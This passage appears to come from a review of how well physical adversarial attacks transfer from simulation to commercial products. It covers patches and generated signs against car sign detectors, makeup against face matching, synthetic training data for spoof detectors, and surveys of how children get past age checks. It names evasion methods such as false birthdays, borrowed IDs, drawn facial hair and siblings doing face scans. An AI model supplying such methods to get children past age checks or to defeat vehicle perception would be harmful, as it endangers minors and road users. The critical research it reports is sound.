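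They then photographed printed patches outdoors and applied the formula to the results. Against the detector its makers originally attacked, RP2 hid a stop sign in an average of 56.8% of frames, but the formula gives a success rate of only 6.6% of drives. The patch worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% at 5 to 10 metres, so a car would almost always read the sign before reaching it. FTE's success rate fell from 47.5% of frames to 5.2% of drives. SIB, which worked in at least 56.6% of frames in every distance range, fell from 87.1% to 45.1%.

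The 6.6% figure is less precise than it looks because the memory experiment did not find the minimum time a car needs to store a sign, only that one second is enough. Wang and colleagues averaged over t from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds. Without averaging, the formula gives RP2 about 15% at 30 mph if t is one second and 2% if t is half a second.

Counting drives instead of frames can also change which attack looks more effective. The hiding version of SIB succeeded about three times as often per frame as the faking version against the model used to design them. But the formula gives per-drive success rates of 87.6% for faking and 45.1% for hiding. On six other detectors, the figures were 64.2% for faking and 12.4% for hiding. A refinement to a faking attack raised its average success rate per frame from under 70% to over 80%, but added less than two percentage points per drive because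 the simpler version already reached 98.2%.

### How much of the failure memory explains

Memory can't fully explain the failed attacks. Both successes were on C2, a car that stores detected signs in memory, and none of the six stop-sign combinations worked on C1, the car that does not. If memory were the main obstacle, C1 should have been the easiest to attack.

The scoring may account for some of this. Wang and colleagues counted an attack on a stop sign as a failure if the car displayed the sign before passing it. If a brief display was enough, the patch had to work all the way to the sign on C1 too, as though C1's software remembered signs, which it does not. But then the attacks failed on C1 because its detector detected the patched sign at some point, which is a failure of transfer. The difference between C1 and C2 could also come from their different detectors, or from luck. If two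 of the 12 stop-sign combinations were bound to work and the car made no difference, both would be on C2 about 23% of the time.

Wang and colleagues cite a second result in support of the memory explanation. They tested the three attacks on six research detectors, applied the hiding formula, and got an average success rate of 12.6% of drives, which they consider close to the 6.67% on real cars. But the 12.6% assumes speeds of 25 to 35 mph, and the real cars were driving at 5 mph. If we put RP2's average frame rates on the six detectors into the formula at 5 mph, with t at one second, the predicted success rate is fewer than one drive in 100,000, but RP2 hid the stop sign from C2 on all three drives.

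A patch may instead work at nearly every distance on a few detectors and poorly on the rest. An average over detectors hides this pattern, as does a formula that treats segments as independent. The drives fit the pattern, since every combination either always worked or never did. If each of the 30 combinations had an independent 12.6% chance of success on each drive, the chance of getting no mixed results would be about six in a million.

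Multiplying the segments' success rates together assumes that the segments are independent. On a real approach, the same patch, car and sunlight are present throughout, so a patch that has worked so far will probably keep working. In the example with 80% success in each of five segments, complete dependence would mean that the patch works in every segment or in none, so hiding and faking would each succeed on 80% of drives. With some dependence, hiding succeeds on between 33% and 80% of drives, and faking on between 80% and nearly 100%. Faking is still easier than hiding, but the gap could be much smaller than the one calculated from the formulas.

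This leaves open why C2 was vulnerable. Wang and colleagues guess that its maker may have made the detector cautious to avoid false alarms, or that the car may use an older model. A patch doesn't have to lower a cautious detector's confidence as much to make it miss an object. An outside tester cannot check either explanation.

### What three drives can establish

Three successes in three drives are enough to show that an attack on C2 can succeed, but three failures are much weaker evidence that an attack doesn't work. An attack that worked on 63% of drives would still fail three times in a row 5% of the time, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate for each of the 28 failed combinations is 63%, which is higher than the 51.6% in the original papers.

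Wang and colleagues argue that they can't calculate statistical significance for a single combination because its results don't vary, and that a few more runs would probably not change them. The standard tests they cite don't work without variation, but the bound can be calculated from the number of runs alone. They are right that more runs are hard to arrange. Testing one car took over two hours, and with 30 runs per combination the light would have changed completely during testing.

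The results are more informative taken together. If ten of the 28 failed combinations had a true success rate of 20%, the chance of seeing no success in their 30 combined drives would be about one in 800. So a moderate success rate could easily have gone unnoticed in one combination, but is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in many.

The overall rate is better calculated from combinations than from drives, since repeat drives gave identical results. Two successes in 30 combinations give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 22%. That interval is too narrow for a claim about cars in general, because the 30 combinations share four cars and 12 patched signs. But it excludes 51.6%, and the conclusion that these attacks transfer badly to these cars is sound.

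### Generated pictures that cars read as signs

Two other studies used diffusion models to make pictures that a car would misclassify as road signs, and both succeeded on real cars far more often than the hiding attacks did. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) asked image generators for stop signs with the wrong colour, shape, lettering or pattern. Research detectors still recognised many of these as stop signs. They then printed 11 of the pictures on an ordinary printer and showed them to the windscreen cameras of a Tesla Model 3. The car displayed a stop sign for eight of them (73%).

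The percentage is a share of the 11 pictures, which the team had picked because detectors gave them high confidence scores on screen. It therefore estimates how often a picture that does well in simulation also works on the Tesla (95% confidence interval 39% to 94%), not how often generated pictures work in general. The team printed no low-scoring pictures for comparison, so the result can't show how useful the on-screen scores were. The pictures were less reliable at other distances, and Sato and colleagues say they may not be an immediate threat to a car moving at speed.

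The paper argues that the result can't be a coincidence, because the successful pictures included blue, green and purple ones and some with the wrong shape. The argument is reasonable, but printing ordinary pictures with the same colours and shapes would have tested it directly.

It is also unclear how many of the 11 would have fooled only the car. If a passer-by also takes the picture for a stop sign, the car's mistake is understandable. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, made new pictures with the same method and showed them to 121 people. When a picture included the word STOP, 68% of viewers saw a real stop sign in it, and without the word, 26% did. The gap was smaller for eight research detectors tested in simulated street scenes, which reported a stop sign in an average of 45.8%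 of images with the word and 15.3% without it.

Ma and colleagues developed their own method, DiffSign, which uses a detector's output to guide the image generator. It succeeded in 82.7% of simulated images against the same eight detectors, and only 21% of viewers saw a real sign. They then tested it on two commercial cars from leading brands, using a false 5 km/h speed limit sign and a false "children crossing" sign. They placed the pictures in front of the car or to one side on a sunny afternoon and drove past ten times in each scenario while a passenger watched the display. The cars showed the false sign on 97% of drives.

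Ma and colleagues cleared the car's memory between drives by moving it away from the site, so that one success could not cause the next. They don't say how many scenarios they ran. The 97% success rate would fit 29 successes in 30 drives, which would give a 95% confidence interval from 83% to almost 100% for these cars and pictures. They tested only two cars and report no drives past ordinary posters.

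Hiding a sign appeared to succeed on 7% of drives and faking one on 97%, as the memory explanation predicts. Memory could also compensate for conditions in which a false sign works less often. In outdoor tests on a research detector, DiffSign's stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but 47.8% at night. At the night-time rate, five independent chances to fool the detector would still produce a false sign on 96% of drives.

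But the hiding and faking studies used different attacks, possibly on different cars, and DiffSign is several years newer than the hiding methods. The Tesla result doesn't obviously depend on memory, since the team held pictures up to the cameras and watched the display. A fair comparison would run both kinds of attack on the same cars, including one like C1 that doesn't store signs. If memory is the main reason faking is easier, the difference should shrink on that car.

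A car that shows a false sign on its dashboard won't necessarily brake for it. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a driving simulator, where the car stopped for DiffSign's false stop sign in all ten runs and for SIB's in none. The simulated car detected SIB's sign only when it was too close for the detection to affect its driving. A single detection may be enough to put a false sign on the display, but the car has to detect the sign early to stop for it.

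### Generated makeup uploaded to face-matching services

Several companies sell online services that compare two face images and return a similarity score. Researchers who generate makeup often use these services to show that their attacks work on commercial products. *DiffAM* (2024), which uses a diffusion model to paint makeup onto photographs so that a recogniser will take the person for someone else, reports average scores of about 70 out of 100 on Face++ and 50 on Aliyun. *Adv-CPG* (2025), which generates whole portraits, reports about 77.5 and 63. Both papers used 100 images from each of two collections. *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2023) used 1,000 images per collection and added a third service, Baidu, but it also reports its results as scores.

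An average score isn't a success rate, because the service's customer decides what score counts as a match. Suppose the threshold is 75. If every image scores 70, none match. If three-quarters score 80 and the rest score 40, the average is still 70, but three-quarters match. The scores can show that one method is stronger than another on the same service, which is what these papers mainly use them for. *DiffAM* also takes its scores as evidence of strong performance "in real-world scenarios", although its tests didn't involve anyone wearing the makeup or standing in front of a camera.

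*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a face recognition system as three stages in a row: a check that the camera sees a live face, a check of image quality, and the match itself. An attack has to pass all three. Uploading files to a matching service tests only the last stage, with images that have not passed through a camera.

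Within that limit, uploads are useful for measuring transfer to a closed model. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) measured this for computed face accessories and reports success rates instead of scores. The table covers accessories over the eyes and nose, designed on the research model ArcFace to make one person pass for another. Each figure is the share of 400 face pairs for which the attack succeeded, using accessories drawn by software.

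| Accessory | Success on ArcFace | Success on three other research models | Success on a commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pattern | 99.5% | 74–88% | 36% |
| Three-dimensional piece | 100% | 82–95% | 87% |

Results on the other research models predicted the three-dimensional piece's success on the commercial service well. They overstated the success of the flat pattern, which had been tuned with expectation over transformation, by a factor of two or more. So even for one kind of accessory on one service, no single correction factor converts success on research models into success on a product. A survey, *Face De-Identification* (2026), calls transfer to unknown commercial systems a central challenge when the attacker can't query them first.

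### Tests in front of a live camera

Nobody seems to have published success counts from a trial in which people wore generated makeup in front of a commercial face recognition product. The corridor trial by Guetta and colleagues used real makeup and live cameras but tested a research model. The live tests on products used accessories, phone screens and face paint, and only one reports a success rate that can be compared with an online score.

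*Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes* tested 3D-printed accessories, worn by people, against two phones and two automated recognition systems with several sensors. The researchers used solid pieces because depth and infrared sensors can expose a flat pattern, which lacks the shape of a face. The pieces fooled at least one phone and one access control system, and *Face De-Identification* reports that they fooled two of each. This is good evidence that a worn object can defeat a complete product, but the number of products fooled doesn't give a success rate because it leaves out how many attempts each one took.

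Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested a commercial recognition camera with five volunteers enrolled in it. To try to stop the camera from recognising them, each volunteer held a phone displaying a computed pattern near their mouth. The researchers compared five methods, with 125 trials of each. They also used the Face++ service and the research model MobileFaceNet to measure how similar the altered face remained to the original, with lower similarity meaning a stronger attack.

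| Method | Similarity, Face++ | Similarity, MobileFaceNet | Success in front of the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling-Attack | 0.804 | 0.20 | 24% |
| Face-Off | 0.787 | 0.26 | 24% |
| AdvMask | 0.784 | 0.30 | 28% |
| DiPA | 0.777 | 0.17 | 48% |
| DiPA with smoothing | 0.755 | 0.15 | 56% |

The two methods that did best on the camera also did best on both online measures, and the camera results for the other three are too close to rank. The online scores were much less useful for predicting the size of the differences. AdvMask and DiPA were only 0.007 apart on Face++, but DiPA's success rate in the camera trials was 20 percentage points higher. The gap between DiPA and its smoothed version was three times as large on Face++, but smoothing raised the camera success rate by only eight points.

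The camera result comes from five people and one product, so the 125 trials are far from independent. A phone in front of the mouth also covers part of the face. Leonenkova and colleagues note that the camera still recognised people who held up a blank screen or a random pattern, which suggests that covering the mouth isn't enough by itself to prevent recognition, but they give no numbers for this control. They did not test the manufacturer's own defences.

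The closest thing to a test of generated makeup on a commercial product is an anecdotal report. For *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) computed patterns of face paint, used an image generator to add them to photographs, and painted them on 20 people. With the strongest pattern, the average recognition accuracy of research models was 26% on the generated images and 80% on the real faces, so the simulation greatly overstated the effect. Yet several participants said their own phones would not unlock with Face ID while they were wearing the paint. The researchers don't say how many people tried, how often, or whether a random pattern would have had the same effect.

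Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that Face ID may use an especially strict threshold because letting in a stranger is a serious mistake. A strict threshold makes it easy to stop a phone recognising its owner but hard to get it to accept someone else. If so, the locked phones are weak evidence about impersonation, which is the aim of the makeup in the upload tests, and even weaker evidence about age checks, where the user needs only to look old enough.

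## Spoof detectors trained on synthetic attacks and tested on real ones

Files uploaded to a matching service bypass a face recognition product's check for a live face. Specialists call this check presentation attack detection, and a program that performs it is a spoof detector. The detector looks for traces of the attack, such as the texture of paper, the pixels of a screen or the edge of a mask.

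Researchers can also test whether generated attacks resemble real ones by training a spoof detector on generated attacks and testing it on real ones. If both kinds of attack share the same traces, the detector should catch the real ones. Success would not show that both kinds fool an age check equally often, because the detector may rely on a detail that doesn't affect the age check, such as a faint screen pattern. Failure is also hard to interpret, since the training and test images usually differ in faces, cameras and lighting as well as in attacks.

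### Two errors and their average

A spoof detector makes an error when it accepts an attack or rejects a genuine user. If it accepts 20 of 200 attacks and rejects 40 of 1,000 genuine users, its error rates are 10% and 4%. The half total error rate is the average of the two, here 7%. A detector that accepts everyone or decides by coin toss has a half total error rate of 50%.

The average gives both errors equal weight, however rare attacks are. If 10,000 people use this detector and 100 of them are attackers, it lets in 10 attackers and turns away 396 genuine users. The average also doesn't show how the errors are divided. An average of 21% could mean that the detector accepts 2% of attacks and rejects 40% of genuine users, which would make it secure but almost unusable. It could also mean that the detector accepts 40% of attacks and rejects 2% of genuine users.

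### Synthetic faces on real paper and screens

Fang, Huber and Damer (2023) built *SynthASpoof*, the best-known synthetic training set for face spoof detectors, by carrying out real attacks with synthetic faces. They generated 125,000 faces with a generative adversarial network and used software to select the 25,000 most suitable for face recognition. They filmed printed copies of 3,800 of these faces, and filmed all 25,000 on screens with three combinations of screen and camera, giving 75,000 screen recordings.

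The attacks therefore involve real paper, screens and cameras. The genuine examples are less realistic because they are image files straight from the generator, and no camera captured them. A detector could learn to treat any image captured by a camera as an attack, and then reject real users. Fang and colleagues mainly report the average of the two errors, which can't show whether this happened.

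The SynthASpoof paper trained two common types of detector, ResNet and PixBis, on its synthetic dataset and tested them on four collections of real faces and attacks. For comparison, it trained the same detectors on one real collection at a time and tested them on the other three. ResNet's half total error rate averaged 26.96% after training on synthetic data and 25.01% after training on real data. For PixBis, the figures were 30.73% and 24.97%.

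The averages combine a large improvement on one collection, Replay-Attack, with worse results on the other three, although Fang and colleagues call the results comparable. Replay-Attack consists mainly of faces shown on screens, and screen recordings make up 95% of the attacks in SynthASpoof. On the other three collections, ResNet's error averaged 33% after training on synthetic data and 25% after training on real data. How good the synthetic set appears therefore depends heavily on the mix of attacks in the test.

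### Why the DINOFAS gap is not the cost of synthesis

*DINOFAS* (Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer detector of that name on the same four collections. The detector builds on DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision model. It learns what genuine faces have in common and treats a face far from that pattern as an attack. Its half total error rate averaged 21.41% when it was trained only on SynthASpoof, and 9.09% when it was trained on three of the real collections and tested on the fourth.

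The table compares these results with ResNet's. The first column of figures gives the average for the three detectors that Fang and colleagues trained on a single real collection.

| Test collection | ResNet, one real set | ResNet, SynthASpoof | DINOFAS, three real sets | DINOFAS, SynthASpoof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU-MFSD | 17.54% | 25.48% | 3.75% | 25.83% |
| CASIA-FASD | 30.81% | 39.22% | 7.59% | 31.30% |
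| Replay-Attack | 26.08% | 8.90% | 17.25% | 9.12% |
| OULU-NPU | 25.62% | 34.23% | 7.77% | 19.40% |
| Average | 25.01% | 26.96% | 9.09% | 21.41% |

The 12-point difference for DINOFAS probably reflects the variety of the training data as well as the use of synthetic faces, because the three real collections contain more cameras, rooms and kinds of attack than SynthASpoof does. When SynthASpoof replaced a single real collection, ResNet did only two points worse and PixBis six. These are different detectors, so subtracting those figures from DINOFAS's 12 points would not give the effect of variety. Training DINOFAS on one real collection at a time would help to separate the two causes, but Ibrahim and colleagues don't report this.

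The design of DINOFAS may also favour training on the real collections. When the researchers removed or changed individual parts of the detector, its average error in the test with three real sets was usually between 12% and 14%. The version they kept had an error of 9.09%, which is somewhat optimistic if they used these results to choose the design. They report no similar comparison for training on SynthASpoof.

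On Replay-Attack, DINOFAS had a lower error after synthetic training (9.12%) than after real training (17.25%). But the higher error after real training may be due more to DINOFAS than to the data. A detector built on DINOv3 without the special parts of DINOFAS had an error of 8.87% on Replay-Attack after training on the same three real collections, about the same as DINOFAS trained on SynthASpoof.

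The choice of detector can matter as much as the choice of training data. Ibrahim and colleagues also list results for two sizes of another detector, FoundPAD, both trained only on SynthASpoof. On CASIA-FASD, the smaller had an error of 27.33% and the larger 9.89%. On MSU-MFSD, both did little better than guessing, with errors of about 46% to 47%. Because results vary this much by detector and test set, a single number can't summarize how well SynthASpoof prepares detectors for real attacks.

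Fang and colleagues found evidence that much of the error comes from the general look of the images. They used MixStyle, which blends broad statistics of the synthetic images with those of unlabelled images from the collection used for testing. This reduced ResNet's average error from 26.96% to 21.75% and its error on CASIA-FASD from 39.22% to 22.78%, though its error on OULU-NPU rose slightly. MixStyle doesn't use labels showing which of these images are attacks, so the improvement probably comes from adjusting to their cameras, colours and lighting. MixStyle also requires images from the setting where the detector will work, which the owner of a new product may not have.

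Researchers could test the effect of synthesis more cleanly by showing photographs of real people on the same paper and screens that Fang and colleagues used for synthetic faces, and filming them with the same cameras. Both sets would then have the same number of faces and the same mix of attacks. The genuine examples would still differ, because nobody can photograph a synthetic person, but the researchers could test how much this matters by using real photographs as the genuine examples in both sets.

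The four real collections are also limited to between 35 and 55 people each. They date from 2012 to 2017, so they contain no recent phones or screens. A detector with an error of 9% on them could do better or worse in a current product.

### Attack images that nobody filmed

In *FaceSpoofLDM*, Dörsch, Grimmer and colleagues (2026) generated images of the attacks as well as of the faces. They trained a diffusion model on SynthASpoof and on a smaller collection of images of T-shirts printed with synthetic faces. The model could then produce what looked like a photograph of a face on a print, a screen or a shirt, although nobody had printed or displayed that face.

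Researchers generated 3,240 images of attacks and 900 of genuine faces and added them to the real training collections. The average error of six networks fell slightly in tests on the real collection left out of training. The benefit was larger when measured by how many genuine users the detectors rejected when set to accept only 1% of attacks. Some detectors got worse on some collections by at least one measure.

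*FaceSpoofLDM* gives some evidence that generated attacks are a useful addition to real ones, but no evidence that they can replace them. Dörsch and colleagues did not train any detector on generated images alone, because earlier work on face recognition had found that this generally lowers accuracy. Training a detector this way would most directly test whether generated attacks contain the same traces as real ones.

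It is also unclear how much the diffusion model contributed, because it was trained on SynthASpoof, and Fang and colleagues had already improved their detectors by adding SynthASpoof itself to real training data. This reduced the average error from 25.01% to 23.34% for ResNet and from 24.97% to 22.35% for PixBis, although each detector did worse in four of 12 pairings of training and test collections. Dörsch and colleagues compare training with and without their generated images, but they don't test adding the same number of filmed images from SynthASpoof, which would show whether generating new ones has any advantage.

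*Privacy-Safe Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2024) describes work by Yadav and colleagues, who found that adding synthetic eye images to a training set, as was done with faces, made iris spoof detectors better at handling unfamiliar data.

The generator is least reliable for the kinds of attack that are hardest to collect. Dörsch and colleagues used it to generate images of people of particular ages and checked the results with commercial age-estimation software. The estimated age differed from the requested age by an average of about 2.5 to 3.1 years for prints and screens but 9.7 years for T-shirts, for which the generator had only 1,141 training images. The generator also loses fine detail when it compresses images. The researchers doubt that this matters much for spoof detection, but it could, because the texture of paper and the pixels of a screen are fine details.

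### A makeup remover with no true ages to check against

Prints and screens leave traces across the whole image, whereas makeup changes a real face. SynthASpoof contains no makeup or false beards, so a detector's success with it doesn't show whether the detector would catch the disguises that testers draw on teenagers' photographs.

In *DiffClean*, Gavas, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to try to remove makeup from an image before age estimation, instead of rejecting the user for wearing it. They trained the model partly on generated makeup and tested it on both generated and real makeup.

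The training and validation set had 600 images. Half were faces to which a makeup-transfer program had added makeup. The other half came from MT, a collection that a later version of the paper, *DiffClean* (2026), describes as real-world makeup. A good result on real faces would therefore not show that generated makeup alone is enough for training.

For the simulated test, Gavas and colleagues added makeup to 2,556 photographs of people of all ages up to 69, using the same makeup-transfer program as in training. The age estimator MiVOLO correctly judged whether the person was under 18 in 82.8% of them. After DiffClean processed the images, accuracy rose to 88.6% and the average error in estimated age fell from 6.56 to 5.71 years.

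Part of the improvement may come from making people look younger in general. Among teenagers aged 15 to 19, the share that MiVOLO put in the right age group rose from 28.8% to 43.0%. Among people in their twenties, it fell from 75.6% to 65.0%, and the number whose age MiVOLO underestimated rose from 24 to 51. A filter that made every face look a year or two younger could have a similar effect. Gavas and colleagues show examples of faces with little or no makeup whose estimated age hardly changes, but they don't report how often this happens. They also don't report the share classified correctly before they added makeup, so we can't tell how much the makeup reduced accuracy.

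For the real makeup, they used three collections of photographs without true ages. The table shows MiVOLO's average estimates.

| Collection | Photographs | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeautyFace | 3,000 | 22.38 years | 21.34 years |
| LADN | 355 | 24.64 years | 22.55 years |
| Makeup-Wild | 384 | 25.56 years | 24.25 years |

The estimates fell by one to two years, but without true ages nobody can tell whether they became more accurate. The "overestimation" and "underestimation" errors that Gavas and colleagues report for these photographs can only be differences between two estimates. Their narrow confidence intervals for BeautyFace describe only the size of the changes, so they don't show whether the changes were correct.

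The simulated test therefore measured a benefit, but it has the same weakness as the retraining of age estimators on drawn overlays, because one program drew the makeup for both training and testing. The real test avoids that weakness but can't measure the benefit. Photographing adults of known age with and without makeup would solve both problems. Running DiffClean on the photographs without makeup would also show how much younger it makes people look when there is nothing to remove.

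### Attacks missing from the training data

A generator can supply more examples of attacks its makers have thought of, but attackers may find others, such as a stretchy fabric mask printed with another person's face. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) tested five published detectors on these masks, which none of the detectors had trained on. The researchers used a phone to film 28 masks on 25 people and three mannequins. They also filmed 100 people without masks.

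The study reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks accepted equals the share of genuine users rejected. The table gives results for masks worn by people.

| Detector | Mask over the face | Mask on the back of the head |
|---|---|---|
| CF | 1.95% | 6.28% |
| DGUA | 3.39% | 4.43% |
| FLIP | 9.07% | 5.89% |
| LMFD | 12.57% | 9.19% |
| GACD | 17.41% | 28.40% |

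A detector can work against an attack missing from its training data. CF and DGUA performed well on the masks, though GACD performed poorly. The ranking also depends on how people wear the mask. CF ranks first when the mask covers the face but third when it is on the back of the head.

Each figure is an average over four versions of the detector, each trained on a different combination of older collections. GACD's results varied widely between versions, with a standard deviation of 20.82 points around an average of 17.41%. At least one version must have done very badly while others did well, so a tester who tried only one could have found GACD much better or much worse than its average.

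Three of the four versions of each detector had trained on CelebA-Spoof, a collection that includes another kind of three-dimensional mask. Manasa and colleagues don't report results for each version separately, so it is unclear whether training on those masks helped.

These error rates are also probably lower than a product would achieve. Researchers find the equal error rate by setting the threshold using the detector's scores for the new masks, but a product's owner has to choose a threshold before the attack appears. A detector might separate masks from faces almost perfectly and still accept most of the masks if its existing threshold is in the wrong place. The study's 51,218 attack images also show only 28 masks, all photographed indoors with the same phone.

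Ibrahim and colleagues tested the DINOFAS detector on a broader range of unfamiliar attacks. Each time, they trained it on 13 of the 14 kinds of attack in a collection and tested it on the remaining one. The half total error rate averaged 4.31%. It was 0.38% for silicone masks, 6.32% for cosmetic makeup, 9.88% for printed photographs and 19.62% for a disguise over the eyes.

Printed photographs are one of the oldest and simplest attacks, but DINOFAS had a much higher error rate on them than on silicone masks when its training data contained no prints. Another detector in the same comparison showed the reverse, with errors of 1.20% on prints and 13.60% on silicone masks. How sophisticated an attack looks is therefore a poor guide to which detectors will miss it. These tests are also easier than tests across collections because the training and test images come from the same source.

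Some newer datasets combine physical attacks with digital ones, in which someone alters the image or video itself. UniAttackDataPlus has 14 kinds of physical attack and 40 kinds of digital attack. In *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used part of it to compare six methods. Their own method had the lowest average of the two errors, at 28.09%.

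That figure needs some caution because one of the older methods had an average error of 71.29%, far worse than guessing. Reversing its decisions would reduce the error to 28.71%, almost as low as the new method's. Perhaps the older method learned something useful but the scoring swapped its "real" and "fake" labels. Guo and colleagues don't discuss this.

Combined detectors also create a problem for anyone who tests a complete product with edited photographs. If the product rejects a photograph of a teenager with a beard drawn in, it may have detected the editing rather than the beard. A real disguise would leave no traces of editing, so in that case the simulated test would underestimate the disguise's success, even if the two beards looked identical.

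### What a standard laboratory test covers

The international standard for testing spoof detectors is ISO/IEC 30107-3, whose current edition dates from January 2023. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) says it covers methods for measuring a detector's performance, rules for reporting the results, and a classification of known attacks. The nylon mask study uses the standard's definitions for the shares of attacks accepted and genuine users rejected.

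The standard covers only attacks at the capture device, such as a person holding a photograph up to a camera. It therefore does not cover tests that use only edited files, such as an uploaded image with a beard drawn on it.

ISO also excludes overall system security and vulnerability assessment from the standard, so a good result applies to the spoof detector, and the rest of the product may still have weaknesses. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 19989-3, covers the security evaluation of presentation attack detection and sets requirements for both the developer and the evaluator. The published version dates from 2020, and ISO (2026) registered a project to revise it in March 2026.

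ISO/IEC 30107-3 is a standard for testing and reporting, so a claim that a laboratory tested a product under it means little without the results. A buyer needs to know which attacks the laboratory presented, how many times it tried each one, and how many genuine users the detector rejected at the same threshold. The number of rejected users matters because a detector can stop every attack by rejecting everyone.

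A few failed attacks don't rule out a real weakness, as with the patches that failed on all three drives past a sign. After ten rejections in a row of one kind of mask, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the acceptance rate is 26%, and after 300 it is 1%. But the bound assumes that attempts are independent, and 300 attempts with one mask, one wearer and one phone are not. Using 30 masks ten times each would better show how the detector handles that kind of mask, though it wouldn't show how the detector handles kinds the laboratory didn't try.

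## How people actually try to pass online age checks

Age checks are one of the few cases in which simulated attacks can be compared with reports of what people actually do. Children in Britain and Australia have faced many more of these checks since 2025, and researchers have asked how they get past them. Some describe drawing on a moustache or wearing a false beard, disguises much like the simulated ones. But the most common methods in surveys are entering a false birthday and using someone else's account, device or ID, none of which requires a disguise.

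### Two surveys of British children

*The Online Safety Act* (2026), a report by the British online child-safety non-profit Internet Matters, includes a survey of 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. The survey ran from 15 September to 1 October 2025, about two months after the child-safety rules of the UK's Online Safety Act took effect. Children chose from a list what they had done in the past two months to reach apps, sites or features closed to them because of their age. Internet Matters counts 32% of the children as having got past an age check.

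*Children's circumvention behaviours online* (May 2026), a survey commissioned by the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers 2,299 children aged 11 to 17. Of these, 39% said they had got past an age check at least once, and another 14% said they had tried but never succeeded. Of all the children, 24% said they had passed themselves off as someone old enough, and an optional follow-up question asked them how.

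| Method | Internet Matters, share of all children | DSIT, share of those who posed as someone old enough |
|---|---|---|
| False date of birth | 13% | 45% |
| Someone else's login | 9% | no figure |
| Someone else's device | 8% | no figure |
| Someone else's ID | 6% | 11% a relative's, 5% another person's |
| A random photo shown to a facial age check | 3% | part of the 6% below |
| Disguise on the child's own face | not on the list | 6%, including altered images |

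A further 7% in the Internet Matters survey had used a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. In the DSIT survey, 10% had changed their apparent location by any method. The two surveys covered different age groups and periods, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but giving a false birthday was the most common method in both.

Disguises seem to be rare. If DSIT's 6% applies to everyone who posed as someone old enough, it represents about 35 children, or 1.4% of the sample, and roughly one in 27 of those who got past a check. The true share could be higher, because some children declined to describe their method, or lower, because the 6% also includes altered images.

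A company testing its facial age estimator can leave false birthdays out of the attack mix, because typing one into a form doesn't attack the classifier, but a regulator who wants to know how many children get into a service has to include them. Far fewer children face a facial check than a date-of-birth form. In the Internet Matters survey, 53% of children had recently met an age check, and 37% of those had used facial age estimation, or about 20% of the whole sample. If the 3% of the sample who used a random photo all belong to that group, about 15% of the children who had a facial check tried to pass one with a photo. A method that is rare among all children can therefore be important for a particular product.

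### The 12-year-old with the moustache

The best-known story from the Internet Matters report comes from its focus groups, not its survey. In February 2026, the researchers held seven online discussions with 23 children and 21 parents in total. One mother said she had caught her 12-year-old son drawing on a moustache with an eyebrow pencil, and that an age check had then put his age at 15. Internet Matters says participants reported multiple instances of drawn facial hair working, but doesn't say how many or whether any were the same story retold.

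The Internet Matters web page mentions drawn facial hair in the same sentence as the survey finding that a third of children had got past a check, and Fortune did much the same, so the two are easy to confuse. The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), the trade body for companies that sell age checks, asked Internet Matters about this. AVPA writes in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that Internet Matters confirmed drawn facial hair came up only in the focus groups. The published list of survey answers doesn't include it, so we can't tell from the survey what share of children drew on facial hair.

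Even if the mother's account is accurate, it doesn't show that the moustache made a difference. Another 12-year-old boy in the focus groups, who mentioned no disguise, said that a facial check on the gaming platform Roblox had also put his age at 15. The boy with the moustache might have got the same result without it. This is the same problem as the missing control edit in the simulations. Washing off the moustache and repeating the check would have provided a control.

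An estimate of 15 would get a 12-year-old past a minimum age of 13, but not past an adults-only check. The account doesn't name the product or its age limit.

### Focus groups after the Australian ban

On 10 December 2025, Australia began banning under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* draws on five focus groups of two to four children, held between that month and February 2026. The 15 participants were Australians aged 12 to 16, recruited through school newsletters, and were mostly middle-class children from cities. The paper sorts the children's methods into three types: giving false information, working around the account system, and changing what the camera sees.

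False information included invented birthdays and other people's ID. Working around the account system could mean simply opening a new account after losing the old one. Several children did even less, because the platform either never checked them or let them back in after a few days. The paper also cites a survey by Australia's online-safety regulator, in which parents reported that about seven in ten children with accounts on several major platforms still had access. Many of these children may never have had to fool a classifier.

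Methods aimed at the camera included makeup, costume beards, poor lighting, recorded footage and other people's faces. The children had realised that a disguise didn't need to look lifelike. They said comic ones, such as a Santa beard, had worked even though they wouldn't have fooled a person.

The accounts of disguises are weaker evidence than those of borrowed faces. In the published quotations, every child who mentions makeup or false facial hair is talking about someone else, and one had partly heard about it online. A 16-year-old boy, however, said he had done the face scan for his younger sister. Another boy described changing the lighting and his expression for his own scan. The paper couldn't include everything the children said, so it may have left out first-hand accounts of disguises.

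When an older brother does the scan for a child, the age estimator may estimate his age correctly, and the child still gets the account. A more accurate estimator would not prevent this. In the Internet Matters survey, 17% of parents said they had actively helped their child get past an age check, and another 9% said they had allowed it.

### What the simulations covered

The two simulation studies of age estimators tested seven changes between them: a beard or stubble (counted as one), a moustache, full makeup, lipstick, eye makeup, grey hair and wrinkles. Children report some of these. Sarridis and colleagues' crude overlays came closest to the reported disguises, and their results were an early sign that a disguise can affect an estimator without looking convincing.

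The simulations were less useful for judging the moustache, because the two simulators' results for it differed by a factor of six. The reports from Britain describe the moustache in more detail than any other disguise, so a tester who had seen them first might have spent more effort on it, for example by photographing adults with drawn-on moustaches.

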